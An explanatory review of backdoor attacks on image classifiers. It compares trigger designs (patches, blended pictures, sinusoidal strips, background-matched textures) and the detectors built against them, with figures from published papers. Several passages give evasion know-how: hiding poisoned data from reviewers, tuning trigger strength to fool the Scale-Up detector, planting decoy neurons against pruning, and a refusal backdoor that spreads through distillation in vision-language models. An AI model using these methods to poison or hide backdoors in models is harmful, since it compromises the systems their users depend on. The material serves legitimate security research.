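# Trigger design in backdoor attacks on image classifiers: patches, blended images, sinusoidal strips, warps and learned noise

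## What a backdoor trigger is, and from whom it has to be hidden

A backdoor attack, sometimes called a trojan attack, tampers with an image classifier so that it works normally on ordinary images but returns the attacker's chosen label whenever an image carries a particular change, the trigger. The trigger can be a white square in a corner, a pair of glasses on a face, a faint pattern over the whole picture or a slight bend in its lines.

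Research on backdoor attacks against neural networks took off in 2017 in response to a practical concern. Training a good classifier takes many labelled images and a lot of computing time, so companies and researchers often pay a cloud service to train the model, download one that somebody else trained, or gather their images from the internet. Each of these shortcuts gives an outsider a chance to interfere. The usual example is a car's road-sign classifier that reads ordinary signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit.

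### How a classifier learns, and how a backdoor gets in

A classifier is a function f with many adjustable weights. It takes an image x, which is a grid of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. Training sets the weights using images with known correct labels. The training program feeds in a batch of images, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The owner then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

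That procedure doesn't test whether a label is true. Suppose an attacker adds some handwritten digits with a white square in the corner to the training set, all labelled "7" whatever digit they show. The weights with the lowest loss now make the network classify any image with the square as "7" and classify the other digits correctly. A large network has enough capacity to do both. The owner's held-back images contain no squares, so accuracy on them still looks good.

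Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, put the attacker's aim into two conditions that a backdoored classifier should meet for every clean image x with true label y:

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y)

B is the injection function, the rule that turns a clean image into one carrying the trigger, and c(y) is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. Two percentages measure the two conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. An attacker needs both to be high, since a buyer would reject a model with poor clean accuracy.

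In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is the same label for every image, so the network labels a triggered cat, ship or truck as "airplane". In an all-to-all attack, each class shifts to the next, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4, and the last class wraps round to the first. The all-to-all version is harder for the network, which still has to recognise the digit before it can give the wrong answer. Some detection software also has more trouble with it.

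### BadNets: a patch in the corner

The starting case for nearly all later work is the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in *BadNets* (2017). Its trigger is a small patch that replaces part of the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, wrote the patch as a formula, given here with Δ for the pattern:

B(x) = x · (1 − m) + Δ · m

The mask m holds one number per pixel. Where it is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the pattern overwrites it. On four neighbouring pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the arithmetic goes like this:

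| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern Δ | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Triggered image B(x) | 40 | 60 | 255 | 255 |

BadNets used only mask values of 0 and 1, but the mask can also take values in between. With m = 0.2, pixel 3 would become 10 × 0.8 + 255 × 0.2 = 59, a tint rather than the white dot that m = 1 produces.

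Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images, so an unmodified digit would not set off the backdoor by accident. They stamped the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the labels they wanted, added them to the training set and trained an ordinary network.

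In the all-to-all version, the backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. It gave the attacker's label to all but 0.56% of triggered digits. The single-pixel trigger was also tested in all 90 attacks that turn one chosen digit into another, and the failure rate on triggered images never rose above 0.09%. The attack still worked when 10% of the training set was poisoned.

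The road-sign experiment is closer to a real danger. The network had to find American road signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, and the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The drop was larger on clean speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% when the network was trained with a picture of a bomb as the trigger instead. An owner who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

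### Who controls the training

Attack papers differ as much in what the attacker can do as in what the trigger looks like, and these two differences are easy to confuse. In a data-only attack, the attacker can add or alter some training images, and the victim trains the model. In a training-control attack, the attacker trains the model and then gives it to the victim.

BadNets assumed that the attacker controls training. Gu and colleagues inserted the backdoor through the data, but in some runs they also had to change training settings such as the step size before the network would learn the task, and they counted that as within the attacker's powers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model's design nor the rest of the training set and can add only a handful to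 a few dozen images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. Their larger poisoned sample was around 50 images in a set of about 600,000 faces, or less than 0.01%.

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases, in which the victim uses an outsider's dataset, an outsider's training service or an outsider's finished model. With each case in that order, the attacker can do more and the defender less. A defender who downloaded a dataset can clean it, change the training and examine the resulting model, whereas one who can only send images to a finished model over the internet can do little more than alter or screen those images.

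A data-only attacker needs a trigger that is strong enough for an ordinary training run to learn from few examples, but faint enough to go unnoticed in files that the victim holds and may look through. These requirements conflict much less when the attacker controls training, because the poisoned images never leave the attacker's computer. The attacker can use as many of them as they like, and can also change the loss or train a second network to produce the triggers. In papers that assume training control, "invisible" can therefore only describe the trigger in images given to the model after training.

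### Four observers

Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that would be hard to notice even for someone examining the poisoned training images. This inspection is possible only when the victim holds the data. It is also difficult, because a reviewer looking through thousands of images normally has no clean original to compare with each one.

Someone who checks the labels can spot poisoned images more easily. Li and colleagues point out that an invisible trigger doesn't hide a mismatch between an image and its label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class.

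The trigger may also have to be hidden from whoever sees the input at test time, such as a guard beside a face scanner or a passenger looking at the road sign. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, doubted that this observer matters much, because classifiers mostly run with nobody watching unless the system raises an alert. They added that a trigger can sit in plain view without arousing suspicion, as sunglasses on a face or graffiti on a wall do. A passer-by would likewise see the yellow Post-it and think nothing of it. For a physical trigger, being unsuspicious is probably more useful than being imperceptible.

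The last observer is software, which may inspect an incoming image, the model itself or both. How faint a trigger looks to a person is a poor guide to whether software will detect it. A shift of a few brightness levels that no person would notice still changes the pixel values, while a large visible object may be statistically ordinary.

### Neural Cleanse: looking for a shortcut

Four tools published between 2016 and 2019 became the standard tests for a new trigger. Nguyen and Tran ran all four in both their 2020 and 2021 papers. Each tool is good at catching a small universal patch, which is one fixed pattern that works on every image, and each relies on a different property of the patch.

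*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, starts from the size of the change needed to make a model assign every image to the same class. In a clean model, getting every image classified as "airplane" takes a large change, because it has to override whatever the image shows. In a model whose backdoor targets that class, changing a few pixels is enough.

The program takes one label at a time and treats it as the suspected target. It starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern, applies them to clean images with the same formula as above, and adjusts both to make this sum as small as possible:

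loss(c, f(B(x))) + λ · |m|

The first term is low when the model classifies the patched images as the suspected label c. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. The program adjusts λ during optimisation so that the patch still flips more than 99% of the clean images to c. The result is roughly the smallest patch that does so. The program repeats this for every label, then looks for one whose patch is abnormally small.

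The program uses an anomaly index to identify infected labels. It finds the median patch size, measures how far each label's patch size is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A label's index is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times that median distance. The program flags a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. For example, if a model with five labels gave patch sizes of 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110, the median would be 90, the distances would be 78, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median would be 10. The label with size 12 would score 78 / 14.826, or about 5.3, so the program would flag it.

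Wang and colleagues tested this on BadNets-style models with a white square in the corner. Every infected model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The program also recovered a patch close to the trigger. For a 16-pixel square, the patch had a total size of 12.00 on the digits and 14.71 on a set of German road signs, and it was in the correct corner both times. On a face model with 1,283 labels, the program flagged the infected label but also 23 uninfected ones.

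The method relies on the trigger being small and working on all images, and on few labels being infected. On road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it could not distinguish infected labels from clean ones when the trigger was a square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. All-to-all attacks are also difficult for it, because no single small patch makes the model assign every class to the same label. Wang and colleagues proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels, and they tested this on a single pair of digits.

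### STRIP: overlaying other pictures

STRIP tests incoming images one at a time while the model is in use. It blends copies of the image with many different clean pictures and passes the blends to the classifier. Gao and colleagues illustrated this with a digit classifier. They poisoned 600 of its 50,000 training images so that a square in the corner triggered the label 7. The predictions varied when they overlaid a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, but were always 7 when the 8 carried the square, because the square survived the blending and dominated the overlaid digit.

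To quantify this, STRIP computes the entropy of the classifier's output for each blended copy, which is minus the sum over all classes of (probability × log₂ probability), and averages it over the copies, 100 of them in the main tests. Entropy is 0 when the classifier assigns all the probability to one class, and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The formula measures uncertainty about each blend, not whether the answer changes from blend to blend. In practice the two go together, because blending two clean images spreads the probability across classes, while a trigger keeps it concentrated on one.

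The defender can set the detection threshold without triggered examples, by measuring the entropy of clean images and choosing a value that would wrongly reject, say, 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with either of two patches. It missed 1.85% on MNIST with the nine-pixel square.

STRIP also caught a large trigger of the kind that Neural Cleanse struggles with, a Hello Kitty picture spread semi-transparently over the entire image. STRIP can detect both this trigger and the patch because they work on any picture. Gao and colleagues conceded that a trigger which works only on certain classes may escape, since the picture STRIP overlays on the input can then change the classifier's prediction. In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and Tran called the universal trigger the "Achilles heel" of the attacks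 up to that time.

### Fine-Pruning: removing idle neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to disable backdoors without first checking whether a model had one. They built on Gu and colleagues' finding that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the road-sign model became active only when the trigger was present. Because such neurons are inactive on clean images, a defender can look for inactive neurons without knowing the trigger.

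The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in that layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons don't respond to any input. Deleting the neurons that respond to the trigger then sharply lowers the attack success rate. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images starts to fall, then restores the lost accuracy with brief further training on clean images, known as fine-tuning.

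Pruning combined with fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. On a road-sign model with a Post-it trigger, it cut the success rate from 99.1% to 28.8%. The remaining 28.8% is less serious than it looks, because this attack counted any wrong answer as a success. Fine-tuning alone left the road-sign attack at 92.1%. Neurons that are idle on clean images contribute nothing to the model's answers on them, so training on those images leaves the neurons' weights unchanged.

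The same paper describes how an attacker who controls training can defeat pruning alone. The attacker prunes the idle neurons first, trains the backdoor into the ones that remain, and then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys. Liu and colleagues found that pruning followed by fine-tuning still removed most of the effect. However, Wang and colleagues reported that the method quickly damaged the accuracy of their German road-sign model. Attack papers now test resistance to pruning by plotting clean accuracy and attack success against the number of neurons removed. An attack passes if no amount of pruning removes the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy.

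### Grad-CAM: where the answer came from

Grad-CAM was never meant as a security tool. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to show people which part of a picture lay behind a classifier's answer. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned feature appears. For a chosen label, Grad-CAM works out how much the label's score would rise if each cell of a map were a little stronger, and averages this over the cells to get one weight w for that map. It then adds up the maps and discards anything negative:

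heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps. The result is a small grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, which the program stretches over the picture to highlight the regions that favour the label.

In a photograph of a dog, the saliency map for the label "dog" should highlight the dog, but if the picture has a BadNets patch in the corner, the map for the target label highlights that corner. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that in a backdoored network, the region behind the target label lay on the trigger. A person can see that something is wrong by looking at the map, without any statistics.

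*SentiNet* (2018) automated the next step. It cuts out the regions that most influence the classifier's answer, pastes them onto clean images, and checks whether those images then get the same label. A dog's ear pasted onto a ship should not reliably change the label to "dog", but a universal patch produces its target label nearly every time. Cutting out the trigger this way depends on it occupying one spot. Nguyen and Tran gave that as the reason small patches are so easy to expose with this method, and why a change spread over the whole image leaves the heat map looking ordinary.

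## Blending a picture into the image

In 2017, before most of these detection tools existed, Chen and colleagues blended a faint trigger across the whole image to hide it from anyone looking through the training images.

Their method lays a second picture over the first, much as a photo editor adds a semi-transparent layer. With k for the trigger picture and x for the clean image, the injection function is

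B(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of the trigger picture. If an image pixel has a brightness of 100 and the trigger pixel over it has 200, then α = 0.02 gives 0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 100 = 102, a change too small to notice. At α = 0.2 the result is 120. Blending uses the same formula as the BadNets patch, but with a mask that equals α everywhere instead of 1 in a corner and 0 elsewhere.

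Subtracting the clean image gives the residual, the pixel-by-pixel difference that the trigger makes:

B(x) − x = α·(k − x)

Blending changes each pixel by at most 255α levels, which is about 5 levels at α = 0.02 and 51 at α = 0.2. The residual varies between images even though the trigger picture is the same, because it depends on how much each pixel differs from the trigger. A pixel that already matches the trigger's brightness doesn't change. Blending also multiplies the original photograph's contrast by 1 − α. This makes no visible difference at α = 0.02, but at α = 0.5 the photograph loses half its contrast.

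### Three versions of the attack

Blending a picture over the whole image is easy with image files but much harder in front of a face scanner, because a person can't lay a cartoon over the camera's view. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second version, accessory injection, which pastes an opaque picture of glasses onto the face and leaves the other pixels unchanged. An attacker can then trigger the backdoor by wearing the glasses, but the glasses are also plainly visible in the poisoned training images.

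The third version, blended accessory injection, applies the blend formula only to the pixels that the glasses cover. In the training images, the glasses are blended in at α = 0.2, which leaves a faint tint around the eyes. At test time the attacker wears the real glasses, which is equivalent to α = 1.

This use of two ratios is the paper's central idea, and it also applies to the whole-image version. Attack success rose with the ratio used at test time, so an attacker has good reason to make the test trigger strong. Only the training images have to get past a reviewer, so only they need a faint trigger. The claim of invisibility therefore applies only to the training images. In the cartoon experiment below, the trigger can be ten times as strong at test time as in the training images, and a person who wears sunglasses as the trigger isn't hiding it at all.

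### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recogniser, on about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, its accuracy was 97.83%. For each attack, they blended the trigger picture into faces they had set aside for poisoning, labelled all of them as one randomly chosen person and added them to the training set. They counted a triggered image as a success only if the model gave that person a probability above 0.85.

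They tried two trigger pictures, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. These are some of the attack success rates they reported:

| Trigger picture | α in training | Poisoned images | Test α = 0.1 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20% | 75.44% | – |
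| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

The cartoon results are more striking than the noise results. A training ratio of 0.02 changes no pixel by more than about five levels, yet 115 such images were enough for 83.00% success at a test ratio of 0.2, and 577 images gave 99.89%. The paper's summary of the experiment emphasizes the noise more, citing success above 97% from 115 images. That figure holds only at a test ratio of 0.5, where half of every pixel's value comes from the noise. At a test ratio of 0.2, the same model gave the target label to 53.74% of triggered images.

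Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. It fell furthest, to 95.59%, with 1,154 poisoned images and the cartoon blended in at its faintest. Blending in a picture other than the trigger never produced the target label.

The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the training set, but they all carry one person's name. The average person in this set has roughly 470 images, so 115 poisoned ones would make up about a fifth of that person's folder, and 577 would make up more than half. A reviewer who opened the folder would see many strangers, however faint the cartoon was. The researchers considered two checks, neither of which compares the faces with the names. The first is counting the images per person, but they pointed out that the clean set was already very uneven. The second, which they tried, is deleting the 5% of training images furthest from the average image.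 This removed none of the images with blended glasses.

The glasses needed even fewer images. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images at a training ratio of 0.2 were enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time when the test images showed the glasses at full strength. Black-framed reading glasses were much harder to learn. The large pair reached only a 7.25% success rate with 57 images, but every pattern passed 90% with 577. The researchers suggested that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face.

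They then tried real glasses on five friends, photographing each of them from five angles. Faint triggers in the training images weren't enough for this attack, so for each friend tested, the researchers also added 20 real photographs of the other four openly wearing the glasses. With sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned images, including those photographs. For the other three, it was still below 100% after 200. The physical attack therefore worked for some people, but it lost some of the concealment of the blended version because the added photographs showed the glasses openly, though glasses on a face still look ordinary.

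In the last experiment, only the final layer of VGG-Face, a 38-layer face recogniser, was trained on the poisoned set. The first 37 layers had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs that the attacker never touched. The cartoon, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test, needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70%, whereas 230 had given 95.70% on DeepID. The noise, blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test, needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

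A likely explanation is that the final layer can only combine features that the fixed layers already compute. Heavy noise probably gives those features values that no real face produces, so the layer can learn the trigger from a few examples, while a faint cartoon barely changes the features. However, the noise was much stronger than the cartoon in both training and testing, so some of the gap may come from the difference in strength rather than the choice of picture.

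### Why noise hides better than a cartoon

Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty as a watermark on the face at a blend ratio of 0.2, but they found the noise hard to notice. They judged this from their own example images and didn't ask anyone else to look. Later researchers showed blended images to other people, in studies covered below.

This observation makes sense, because visibility depends on how the changes are arranged as well as how big they are. A cartoon has large flat areas with sharp outlines. Where a white area meets a black line, blending at 0.2 creates a step of 51 brightness levels along the line. People easily notice long edges and familiar shapes, even pale ones.

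Each pixel in the noise picture has its own random value between 0 and 255. The standard deviation of these values, roughly their typical distance from the average, is about 74 levels, and blending at 0.2 reduces it to about 15. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the changes largely cancel, and the random part averages only about 1.5 levels over a block of 10 by 10 pixels. The viewer sees a slight loss of contrast and a fine grain, and the image could easily pass for a photograph taken in poor light.

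### Training at one strength, testing at another

For several years most attacks used the same trigger in training and testing. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) pointed out that such attacks are vulnerable when the trigger in a test image doesn't match the one used in training, and explored how a defender might exploit this. That seems to contradict the 2017 results, where a deliberate mismatch helped the attacker.

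The effect of a mismatch in trigger strength depends on whether the trigger is stronger in training or at test time. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on triggers of different strengths for seven kinds of attack, then tested each model at every strength. In one set of runs, they blended Hello Kitty into 5% of all CIFAR-10 training images. A model trained at a blend ratio of α = 0.1 gave the target label to 99.98% of test images at α = 0.3. A model trained at α = 0.3 and tested at α = 0.1 did so for 10.19%, which is about chance for ten classes.

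One way to picture this is that the network learns a score for how much of the trigger an image contains, with a cut-off somewhere below the strength used in training. A stronger trigger easily exceeds the cut-off, but a much weaker one doesn't. The 2017 table shows the same pattern, as the model trained on noise at 0.2 hardly ever responded to noise at 0.1.

A trigger can also be too faint for the network to learn. When Lin and colleagues trained with the cartoon at a blend ratio of 0.01, the attack succeeded on only 37.92% of images, even at a test ratio of 0.3. The noise needed a higher training ratio than the cartoon. After training at 0.05 and testing at 0.3, the cartoon succeeded on 88.54% of images and the noise on 17.64%. So on these small photographs, noise was harder for the network to learn as well as harder for people to see. An attacker who switches from a cartoon to noise can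 use a higher ratio without being noticed, but may also need that higher ratio for the network to learn the trigger.

They also tested the blended trigger physically, using translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. The attack could succeed when the sheet was stronger than the training trigger and failed when it was weaker. Success rates were generally lower than with digital images, but the results suggest that a whole-image blend is less impractical in front of a camera than it seemed in 2017.

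An attacker who is more worried about detection software at test time might do the opposite and make the trigger fainter at test time than in training. Scale-Up is a detector that amplifies an incoming image's pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Lin and colleagues scored it by the area under the curve, where 1 means perfect separation of clean and triggered images and 0.5 means guessing. With the trigger at full strength in both phases, Scale-Up scored 0.96. Lowering the test trigger to 0.7 of full strength cut the score to 0.62, while attack success fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%. An attacker can therefore use the fainter trigger in whichever phase they expect inspection, as long as the gap between the two strengths isn't too wide.

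*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer attacks also change the training images less than the test images, so an attack's measured visibility depends on which set the evaluator picks. The sinusoidal trigger, described next, can also be stronger at test time than in training.

Papers use the name "Blended" for different triggers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses it for a three-by-three-pixel patch blended in at 0.2, rather than a cartoon blended over the whole picture. The blended trigger in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) changes some pixels by 40 levels or more, which the paper describes as "not imperceptible". By the residual formula, a change that large requires a ratio of at least 0.16. A result for "Blended" is therefore hard to interpret without the trigger picture and both ratios.

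### From a different strength to a different trigger

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, took the mismatch further by poisoning the training set with one trigger and testing the model with a family of other patterns it had never seen. They used their own model as a stand-in for the victim's and chose patterns that produced internal features similar to those of the training trigger.

The main CIFAR-10 test poisoned 1% of the training set. The original trigger succeeded on 99.5% of images, and the unseen patterns succeeded on 97.1% on average. Patterns from outside the searched region succeeded on only 10.1%, so the model had not become sensitive to just any disturbance. Unlike the 2017 attack, this one limits how visible the trigger may be at test time as well as in training. A defender who finds the training trigger and filters it out is still vulnerable, because the other patterns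 can still set off the backdoor.

### Matching the background

The residual α·(k − x) can be small because α is small or because the trigger picture k is close to the underlying image x. Chen and colleagues made α small. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, chose a k close to x to attack vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in words. The backdoor makes the model refuse to answer when the trigger is present.

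Their main trigger is a square in the corner of the image. It takes part of its colour from the area it covers and carries a fine texture that is the same in every image. The texture is weaker on smooth images and follows the local detail on busy ones, since grain that shows up against a clear sky is hard to spot in leaves or gravel. Because the colour partly matches, they could use a blend ratio of 0.7, whereas the blended training images of 2017 never went above 0.2. The square relies more on matching its surroundings than on being faint. On a smooth image, their settings give the texture a standard deviation of about 40 levels, nearly three times that of the 2017 noise at 0.2.

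For their hardest case, they went back to random noise over the whole image, at a ratio of 0.05. They were studying distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the word probabilities of a "teacher". The attacker controlled only the teacher, and the student's training images had no trigger. In one pair of models, the student still picked up the backdoor and refused to answer on 73.03% of triggered images and 5.00% of clean ones.

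The ratio had a large effect here too. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.10 increased the student's refusals on triggered images from 27.37% to 82.53%, but refusals on clean images doubled to 10.10%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the fine texture in natural photographs slightly resembles the noise, so clean images can weakly activate the teacher's backdoor and pass it on to the student, though they say the mechanism is still unclear. If they are right, the resemblance to ordinary texture that hides the noise from people also makes it harder for the attacker to keep clean images from activating the backdoor.

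## Sinusoidal strips: a faint wave with correct labels

Chen and colleagues' poisoned face images had the wrong names, which could reveal the attack even when the trigger was faint. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) tried to remove that clue in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption Without Label Poisoning*. Their clean-label attack alters only images of the target class, so a poisoned image labelled as a speed-limit sign does show a speed-limit sign. Later papers call the attack SIG, after the sinusoidal signal it added to images of road signs.

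A defender can find wrong labels without looking at every image. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a training set of 50,000, of which 100 had a BadNets patch and a new label. They sorted the images by loss, with the least plausible labels first. About 20 of the first 300 images were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

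### Why correct labels make the backdoor harder to learn

When an attacker labels a picture of a cat "dog", only the trigger supports that label, so the network has to learn the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the picture labeled "dog" does show a dog. The network can predict the label from the dog alone, which already makes the loss small, so training does little to link the trigger to the label.

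Turner and colleagues measured the effect by stamping the BadNets patch only on images of the target class. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one target class. To raise it, they distorted the poisoned images slightly, making the content harder to classify and the patch more useful. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reported a similar benefit just from choosing different images to poison. With SIG poisoning 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, the attack was more successful when the poisoned images were hard for a network to learn.

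Barni and colleagues instead poisoned a large share of the target class, between 20% and 40%. They wanted any image with the signal to get the target label, and clean images of the target class to still get it too. The network doesn't learn the signal if the share is too small, but if it is too large, the network depends on the signal and stops learning what the class looks like.

A 2018 attack changed only one pixel, setting its blue value to zero in every training image of a class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) explain in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that the network then needed the altered pixel to recognise the class, so it failed on clean images of that class.

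### A ramp for digits and a wave for road signs

SIG's injection function is B(x) = x + v, where v is the same signal for every image. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and can decide at test time which other classes to attack.

Despite the attack's name, the digit experiments didn't use a sine wave. They used a ramp, which brightens the image steadily from left to right:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

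Here i is the row, j is the column, m is the width of the image in pixels and Δ is the strength in brightness levels. On a 28-pixel-wide digit with Δ = 30, the ramp adds about 1 level in the first column, 15 in the middle and 30 at the right edge. Barni and colleagues reasoned that a person wouldn't notice such a gradual change on the almost uniformly dark background of an MNIST digit, while a network would detect it easily.

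Photographs of road signs are much busier. The researchers expected a ramp to be hard for the network to detect in them, and their tests confirmed it. They therefore switched to a wave:

v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2πjf/m)

In this formula f is the number of complete cycles across the image, not the classifier. For the road signs, m was 32, Δ was 20 and f was 6, which gives one cycle every 5.3 pixels. The first eight columns change by these amounts:

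| Column j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | +18.5 | +14.1 | −7.7 | −20 | −7.7 | +14.1 | +18.5 | 0 |

The row number doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every row changes in the same way, which produces vertical strips. All three colour channels get the same change, so the strips vary in brightness but add no colour.

The changes have a standard deviation of about 14 levels, close to the 15 levels for Chen and colleagues' noise at a blend ratio of 0.2. Regular strips are probably easier to spot than random grain of the same strength. Barni and colleagues, who also judged from their own example images, described the wave as almost, though not perfectly, invisible. In their 2021 overview, Guo, Tondi and Barni called both the ramp and the wave "pretty strong". The wave's regularity also makes it stand out in a frequency spectrum,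 which a later section covers.

### How well it worked

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Poisoning 30% of one digit therefore means altering about 1,800 images, or 3% of the whole training set. These are the attack success rates on the other nine digits after training with a ramp of strength 30:

| Target digit | Test Δ = 30 | Test Δ = 40 | Test Δ = 60 | Test Δ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
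| 2 | 71% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| 9 | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% |

For some digits, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of images poisoned. With 20% of the 4s poisoned, the attack succeeded on 23% of images at a test strength of 30 and on only 44% at 80. With 40% poisoned, the success rate was at least 69% for all four targets. The success rate dropped rapidly when the poisoned share fell below 20%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% even with 40% of the class poisoned.

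For the road signs, the researchers used the 16 most common classes in a German dataset, with about 1,000 training images each. They poisoned 20% of one class, which is about 200 images or 1.25% of that training set, with a wave of strength 20:

| Target sign | Test Δ = 20 | Test Δ = 30 | Test Δ = 40 | Test Δ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h speed limit | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Another speed limit | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
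| A prohibition sign | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| A danger sign | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

These figures overstate the attack's success because each one averages only the seven classes that were easiest to attack. For the 50 km/h sign at a test strength of 20, the average over all 15 classes could be anywhere from 34% to 73%. The attack generally worked best on other speed-limit signs, which already resemble the 50 km/h sign.

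Poisoning a larger share of the class hardly helped. Barni and colleagues concluded that the network learned the wave, but that the wave often had to be rather strong at test time to change the network's decision. At a strength of 60, light and dark strips differ in brightness by up to 120 levels, which is easy to see. As with the blended attack, the claim of near-invisibility applies only to the training images.

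The network could also distinguish between waves of different frequencies. The researchers added a six-cycle wave to training images of the 50 km/h sign and a three-cycle wave to those of the prohibition sign. At a test strength of 60, the six-cycle wave produced its target label 90% of the time and the three-cycle wave 67%, again averaged over the seven easiest classes.

Zhao and Lao (2023) got weaker results when they repeated the road-sign attack in *UltraClean*. They poisoned 30% of the target class at strength 20 and tested at strength 80. Across the ten target classes where the attack worked best, its success rate ranged from 17% to 74% and averaged 55%. Their training set had only about 5,000 images, which may explain part of the difference.

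They then tried to filter out the poisoned images with a program that smooths each training image in two ways, measures how much the model's output changes, and discards the images with the largest changes. Discarding 10% of the training set caught 9.45% of the poisoned images, no better than chance. Discarding 30% caught 39.86%, and after retraining, attack success fell from 51.53% to 1.91% and clean accuracy fell from 95.49% to 88.54%. The backdoor failed even though about 60% of the poisoned images remained, which fits Barni and colleagues' finding that the attack needs a large share of the class.

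### What correct labels cost

Barni and colleagues wrote that their attack needs ten times the percentage of poisoned images that attacks with false labels need. They compared it with the 1–4% used by Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*. But Liao and colleagues' figure is a share of the whole training set, while the 20–40% for SIG is a share of one class. In one of their road-sign experiments, Liao and colleagues added 6,000 poisoned images, a ratio of 2.8%, which is about the same as the 3% of MNIST that SIG poisons when it alters 30% of one digit's images.

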